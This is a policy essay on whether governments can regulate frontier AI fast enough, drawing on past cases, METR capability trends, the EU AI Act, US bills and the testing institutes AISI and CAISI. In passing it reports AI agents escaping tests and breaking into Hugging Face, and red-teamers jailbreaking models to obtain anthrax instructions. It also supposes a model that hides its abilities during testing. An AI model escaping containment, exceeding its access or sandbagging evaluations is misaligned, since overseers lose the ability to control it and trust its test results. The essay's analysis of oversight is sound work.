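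Boeing wanted to compete with a new Airbus model without designing a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down in certain conditions, and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots did not know the system existed.

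The FAA did not have enough people to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorised some Boeing employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The employee was concerned about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, which later contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, but did not tell the FAA. The report also describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test pilot's finding and had no legal duty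 to do so.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers overruled some of the agency's own experts on other Boeing designs at the company's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of those who responded did not expect anyone to address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason for not reporting them. In an earlier settlement over repeated violations, Boeing had paid an initial $12 million, about 0.015% of its gross profits in the period when most of the violations occurred.

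One party's staff wrote this account, and it blames the FAA strongly. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If it did, the problem is arguably worse, because an aircraft model that met every requirement had two crashes in five months.

The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX killed 189 people in October 2018. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

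Once the FAA acted, it grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. When a panel blew out of another MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected planes the next day. The agency had learned to act faster, but only after two crashes. The 2024 accident also showed that Boeing still had serious manufacturing problems.

AI regulators could easily repeat the original mistake. The most knowledgeable people work for the developers, so a government that lacks staff will be tempted to rely on the developers' own tests. An agency also couldn't tell whether the outside auditors that companies hire under the White House accord do honest work unless it could repeat some of their tests.

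### How AI compares

Five factors might explain why some responses were faster: how many actors had to change, whether people could see the harm, whether a substitute existed, how much expertise the government had, and how much money the regulated parties stood to lose. The scores below are rough judgements, and each "yes" marks a condition that should make a response easier.

| Case | Few actors | Visible harm | Ready substitute | Expertise in government | Little money to lose |
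|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Partly | From 1985 | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Derivatives | Yes | From 2008 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Social media | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |

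With only six past cases and five factors, almost any theory could be made to fit this table. It is more useful for ruling out claims about single factors. Having few actors isn't enough to ensure a quick response, since a few large banks dominated the American derivatives market and Congress still took 12 years to act. Visible harm isn't always necessary either, since scientists paused recombinant DNA research before anyone had fallen ill from it.

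The number of actors involved is only partly favorable to governing AI. One government could regulate most of the leading developers, but a lasting limit would also have to cover Chinese developers and models that anyone can download. This makes the problem look more like controlling nuclear weapons than regulating aircraft.

The harm from AI is only partly visible. Everyone could see that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and investigators could trace what they did. A model that hid its abilities during testing would leave no comparable evidence until it used them. The ozone layer is a somewhat hopeful precedent. American regulators acted on a chemical theory seven years before anyone reported the hole, though they had a cheap alternative to spray cans.

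Safer substitutes are harder to find for AI. Biologists could use weakened bacteria and still do their experiments, but the general ability that makes a frontier model valuable is also much of what makes it dangerous. Narrower systems could replace it for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but they would not satisfy a developer that wants to sell a machine able to do most office work.

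Government expertise in AI has grown since AISI and CAISI began testing models. But the FAA came to depend on Boeing even though it had far more experience with aircraft than either institute has with AI.

Money is probably the greatest obstacle. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them, so it could stop making them and hope to profit from the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their revenue from their models, so a strict limit on frontier AI would threaten their main business. They have the means and the motive to resist a limit that also favoured their rivals.

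Several of the fastest responses came from institutions that already had the power to act, which is not one of the five factors. The FAA could ground a plane, and NIH could withdraw a grant. Italy used an existing data protection law to restrict ChatGPT within about 120 days of its release, according to *Exploring Known Unknowns*. By contrast, governments had to negotiate the nuclear treaty and the Digital Services Act from the beginning. No American agency has a clear, established power to stop a dangerous training run, so AI scores poorly on this factor too.

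In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share index fell by 9.16%, just short of the 10% that would have triggered a general halt in trading. *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* records that the SEC published rules for new circuit breakers on 10 June, which paused trading in an individual stock if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rules were narrow, and the SEC did little about high-speed trading in general for years afterwards. But they came five weeks after the crash, whereas Congress took nearly five years after the crash of 1929 to create the SEC.

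## Whether lawmaking can keep pace with AI

Most governments would have to pass a law before they could act on frontier AI as quickly as the SEC did after the Flash Crash. How far they fall behind depends on how long the law takes and how much AI changes in the meantime.

### How METR measures progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them so it can measure how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

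A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers are also new to each project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon could not necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

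In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Early in 2026 METR added longer tasks, and the trend since 2024 turned out to be much steeper. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts it at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, a reasonable round figure.

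Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it probably had too few of these for the best models. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Models still did badly where the work required judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

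Outsiders have checked METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring for a comparison with lawmaking, which needs only the doubling time, although a systematic error in the human times could make any one model's horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that doublings are not equally hard. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

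### The AI Act in doublings

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. About 63 months later, in August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would double nine times in that period and become about 500 times longer. If it doubled every four months, it would double sixteen times and become about 65,000 times longer. The faster trend began only in 2024, so the best estimate for this period uses seven months until the end of 2023 and four months afterwards. That gives a little over twelve doublings, or roughly a 5,000-fold increase.

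METR's horizon measures skill at well-defined tasks that a computer can mostly score, so its growth does not mean that AI became 5,000 times more dangerous while the EU deliberated. Harm also depends on who uses a model, what safeguards it has and how well the victims defend themselves. The horizon could double several times without adding much danger, and then one modest improvement in finding software flaws could add a great deal.

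Progress on real work also looks less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at a few hours at most, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older tasks stopped being a reliable measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do. He may well be right about the level, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rising quickly compared with the pace of lawmaking.

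AI progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. If that continued, a legislature would have to pass laws in about half the time to avoid falling further behind.

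Reporting duties and whistleblower protections don't go out of date when models improve. Delay matters most when the thing a law regulates changes while legislators are still writing it, as happened with the AI Act. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as choosing job applicants, and contained almost nothing about models that can do many things. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the European Parliament then added duties for the companies that make such models. The slow process helped in this respect, because an Act finished in early 2022 would have needed a second law almost at once.

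### Delay and enforcement in Europe

| Step | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 19 |
| Parliament adopts its version, with rules for general-purpose models | June 2023 | 25 |
| Negotiators agree on a final version | December 2023 | 31 |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
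| The first bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties on high-risk uses apply | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties on AI in products such as medical devices apply | August 2028 | 87 |

Writing and passing the Act took 39 of the 63 months. Legislators chose to make the other 24 a grace period so that companies and officials could prepare.

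The duties for high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit decisions, policing and running critical infrastructure, were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them six days before the first would have begun. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities. The duties will start on the new fixed dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators amend the Act once more.

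The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so this change took about eight months. European legislators can evidently move quickly when a deadline is close and much of industry wants the change. They also used the amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

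The Commission can now inspect frontier developers' models, restrict access to the European market and fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far, though, it has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest models received additional questions, and that officials had been very cooperative with the companies before August.

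On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had done so. But she said her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She suggested the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

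The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or restricted a model by early December. Four months is too short to call that a failure, since Virkkunen said enforcement always starts with information requests and that investigations could follow. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the Commission's powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Still, the EU has a legal basis for demanding answers after an incident, which the American government mostly lacks.

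### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In September the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said of the developers that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had settled on a plan, and that some members doubted Congress needed to act. Still, Congress has many bills before it, and three of them would require developers to take specific actions.

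The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the broadest. It would require developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to publish a safety framework, hire independent auditors and report incidents. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one that the developer used only internally, if the secretary found that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

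Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make developers give the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, access to powerful models before releasing them or after changing them substantially. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. A June 2026 executive order already provides for such reviews, but they are voluntary, according to MeriTalk.

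The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

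Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. The American AI Security Act has a similar gap, because its reviews come before release and the model broke out before that stage. Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers models that a developer keeps to itself, but a break-in at one company might not count as an imminent catastrophe under that act.

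A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by pausing advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from it. Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for risks such as loss of control.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills by early December. Lieu wants his bill to pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Congress will probably pass its annual defence bill in that period, but the AI provisions with the most support there concern chip exports rather than model safety.

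### State laws and the fight to override them

Some states acted before Congress. California's law on frontier developers, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest ones to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who reveal dangers. The bill took about a year from introduction to effect, long enough for three doublings at four months each. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, the process took nearly two years, or about six doublings.

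New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law, which took effect on the same day as California's, regulates the use of AI rather than its development. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and requires them to disclose when they use it for decisions such as hiring.

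The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. The Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. AISI therefore still tests models without a legal right to access them.

American developers would rather follow one national law than fifty state ones. Their main trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that nearly all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA's economist assumes.

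The group's argument is stronger where laws actually conflict. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, mentioned states that require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. He also warned about costs for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), though frontier safety laws mostly exempt them.

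In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried other ways to limit these laws. His order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group EPIC's objection that only Congress can override state law in this way.

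The pressure has had some effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without opposition but died in the state senate after the White House told the senate it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

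As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Fiefia objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a doubling every four months would mean nine doublings in that time. A freeze would do little harm if Congress regularly revised its own law, but Congress has not yet passed one. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would replace weaker state laws and leave stricter ones alone. This would let states respond to new dangers, but companies would still face rules that vary by state, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as stricter.

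### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure combines two subjects. Many people object to data centres because of electricity bills and water use, so a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of the voter's views on pre-release testing. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that also deals with the energy costs of data centres, but no frontier safety bill has got that far.

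The new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, but passing laws is harder. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach that.

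Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress, possibly without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want to keep the subject for themselves. Baumgartner and Jones's theory would lead us to expect such rivalry before a burst of policy change, though the rivalry could also delay a bill.

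### Laws that can change faster

Legislators have several ways to keep a law from falling behind. The most common is to set a goal and let an agency write the details, which it can later change without a new vote. The Kill Switch Act, for instance, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write the rules, an ambitious deadline given that American workplace safety standards have taken more than seven years on average. Under the AI Act, delegation only moved the delay to a later stage. The Act left much of the technical detail on high-risk uses to standards bodies, and their lateness became a reason to postpone the duties.

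Delegating to an agency also makes a law depend on whoever runs the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the power to stop a dangerous model would belong to the secretary of commerce, who serves a president who has called the warnings a hoax. In 2024 the US Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so developers would have a better chance of defeating rules based on vague instructions from Congress.

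Thresholds based on training compute can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would begin at 10^26. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 27 months, and a developer could build something just as dangerous without coming under the American bill. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more ordinary companies above the threshold.

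The European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature must still pass them. Europe's method is faster, but it leaves companies less certain which rules will apply when a model is finished, and they can lobby for an exemption at every revision. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is based on revenue, so it would not cover a model that a developer never sells, and the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased.

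A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider rules that may no longer make sense. But they may renew broad powers with little change, as they did with the Patriot Act, or let a useful law lapse by accident. In 2025, a widely supported American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired during a government shutdown, leaving nothing in its place for six weeks. A short sunset on AI rules would keep them current, but it would use up legislators' time and let developers hope they could wait for the rules to end.

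The American AI Security Act instead sets a deadline for the government. The NSA has at most 60 days, or about half a doubling time, to review a model, and if it doesn't finish, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also lets an administration that dislikes reviews avoid them by doing nothing. American drug law once had the same flaw. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, usually 60 days. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock each time. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress required the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

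## Whether governments have the staff, money and access to judge AI systems

Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide's approval because she was a doctor and pharmacologist who could tell when a company's evidence was weak. If Congress ordered officials to review AI models, some of those officials would need to know AI as well as she knew drugs. The public bodies that come closest to having that expertise today are AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

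The figures below for the AI Security Institute (AISI) come from its *About* page. CAISSI's budget comes from the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), which calls the centre "tiny".

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
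| Technical staff | More than 100 | Few | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models |
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Can demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer |
| Access to models | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before release, if the developer agrees | By legal order, mainly for models on the European market |
| What it publishes | Many test results and testing tools | Stopped publishing its reports by August 2026 | Guidance and a code of practice for developers |

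Britain's AISI has the most testers but can't compel a developer to do anything. The EU AI Office can fine developers, but it has about a third as many people to judge whether a fine is justified. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends about an eighth as much as Britain on testing their models.

Press reports give larger figures for AISI. Mint says the British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts its total backing at £360 million. Both sums must cover several years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, the new money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%.

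### How Britain built a testing institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is good evidence that governments can attract people who understand AI. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to its blog, and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024. It now has more than three times as many.

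AISI hired well-known people first, which made it easier to hire others. Its chief technology officer is Jade Leung, who argued in 2019 that companies should lead on AI governance and later ran OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist. AISI could also offer researchers the chance to compare unreleased models from rival developers, which no developer can. A researcher at Anthropic, for example, mostly sees Anthropic's own unreleased models.

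AISI tests models in several ways. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* describes automated tests that ask a model hundreds of questions to assess its abilities quickly. Experts also red-team the model, which means they attack it directly. In the slowest tests, ordinary volunteers or students attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model improves their performance. This last kind of test comes closest to measuring what a government cares about, which is how much a model helps people do harmful things, because a model can know a lot of chemistry without being much help to a novice working at home.

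The red team has had little trouble finding weaknesses. The New York Times watched four of its members send an unnamed chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, a total of 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

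Beaumont, who was then director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), writes that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic exposed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to fixes. In its first published results, in May 2024, AISI reported that even basic jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules, worked on the models it tested. By late 2025 its experts needed several hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every kind of forbidden request, up from minutes a few model generations earlier, according to Computer Weekly. AISI can't take all the credit, since developers have their own safety teams and reasons to fix embarrassing flaws.

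AISI has also influenced other governments. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was too good at hacking for general release. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, then said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Australia has since opened a similar centre.

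In under three years, a government went from having almost no such expertise to finding dangers that developers had missed. To refute the "no adults" position, it would also need the power to hold a dangerous model back, and AISI lacks that power. Ilott and Leung stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and developers have gone on selling models in which it found gaps.

### CAISSI's bad year

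The American centre started in much the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology set it up in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements had no legal force. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and told the centre to focus on national security and foreign AI systems. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

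In April 2026 the administration hired a director of the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

AISI has changed directors too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted in 2025. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete had the job. But AISI kept testing and publishing throughout, so a change of director need not seriously disrupt such a body's work.

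In July 2026, CAISI and AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. But by August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Outsiders now can't tell whether it is finding no problems or withholding what it finds. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it seems to think the centre is too weak.

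In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The sources were two anonymous former officials, so the details may be wrong. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

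The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to its new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science advisers. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, as saying, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies". Kupor said in October that he wanted independent auditors to report to company boards, with officials able to verify the results.

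This plan is sensible, but someone in government has to do the verifying. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it has no permanent director. The critics' fear is harder to assess, because outsiders can't tell a suppressed report from one that was never written. Publishing a finding that embarrassed a large American developer would be good evidence of the centre's independence.

### The June 2026 order

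In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public doesn't know what standards the government asks a model to meet. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or even say whether a review took place.

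There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and a detailed account of how a model helps to make a weapon would help someone make one. AISI withholds some of its results for the same reason. But the White House could say which risks it tests for, and what happens when a model fails, without revealing the questions.

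The order also asks for no more than thirty days. In that time, officials could put automated questions to a model and attack its safeguards, but a careful study with volunteers usually takes longer. If they found something alarming on the last day, they could only ask the developer to wait.

The public learns about the reviews largely from the companies. In September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". He may well be right, but his company has an interest in saying so. The order could still help officials a good deal even if the public learns very little from it.

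### The models AISI did not get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved American organisations without AISI having tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. De Zoete told a committee of MPs that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. The Financial Times, citing British officials, suggested at the time that the decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

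Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

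An American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security argument is reasonable for a model that finds software flaws, since whoever gets it first can repair their own systems first. But it justifies a short delay better than it justifies keeping out an ally's testers until after a release.

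It is unclear how much access AISI lost. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra before its public release that same month, so it had not lost access to everything, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more partners access as quickly as possible.

The White House reversed its ban in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before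 Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped secure the deal.

The interruption lasted about six weeks, and a minister and a king helped to end it. AISI's staff and budget had no effect on it. A columnist in Mint had argued in September that the institute should have real authority, because she saw little point in monitoring a dangerous technology without the power to stop it. In 2024 the government announced plans to put AISI on a legal footing, but it has not yet done so.

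A British law could give developers a reason to cooperate by forbidding them to sell untested models in Britain, but it could not make them defy their own government, which earlier in 2026 stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Compulsion might also make developers less open with AISI. They now show it more than they would have to show an inspector, partly because it can't punish them for what it finds.

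### Pay and security clearance

AISI's staff, apart from its senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The normal American federal pay scale stops at roughly the same level. Some AISI researchers have turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars to work there.

Shares make the gap much wider. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

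A government can hire about a hundred people on these terms, as AISI has, because enough researchers care about the work, but it may not be able to hire a thousand. Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Their next employer may be a company they have been testing, and a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to be less critical of its models.

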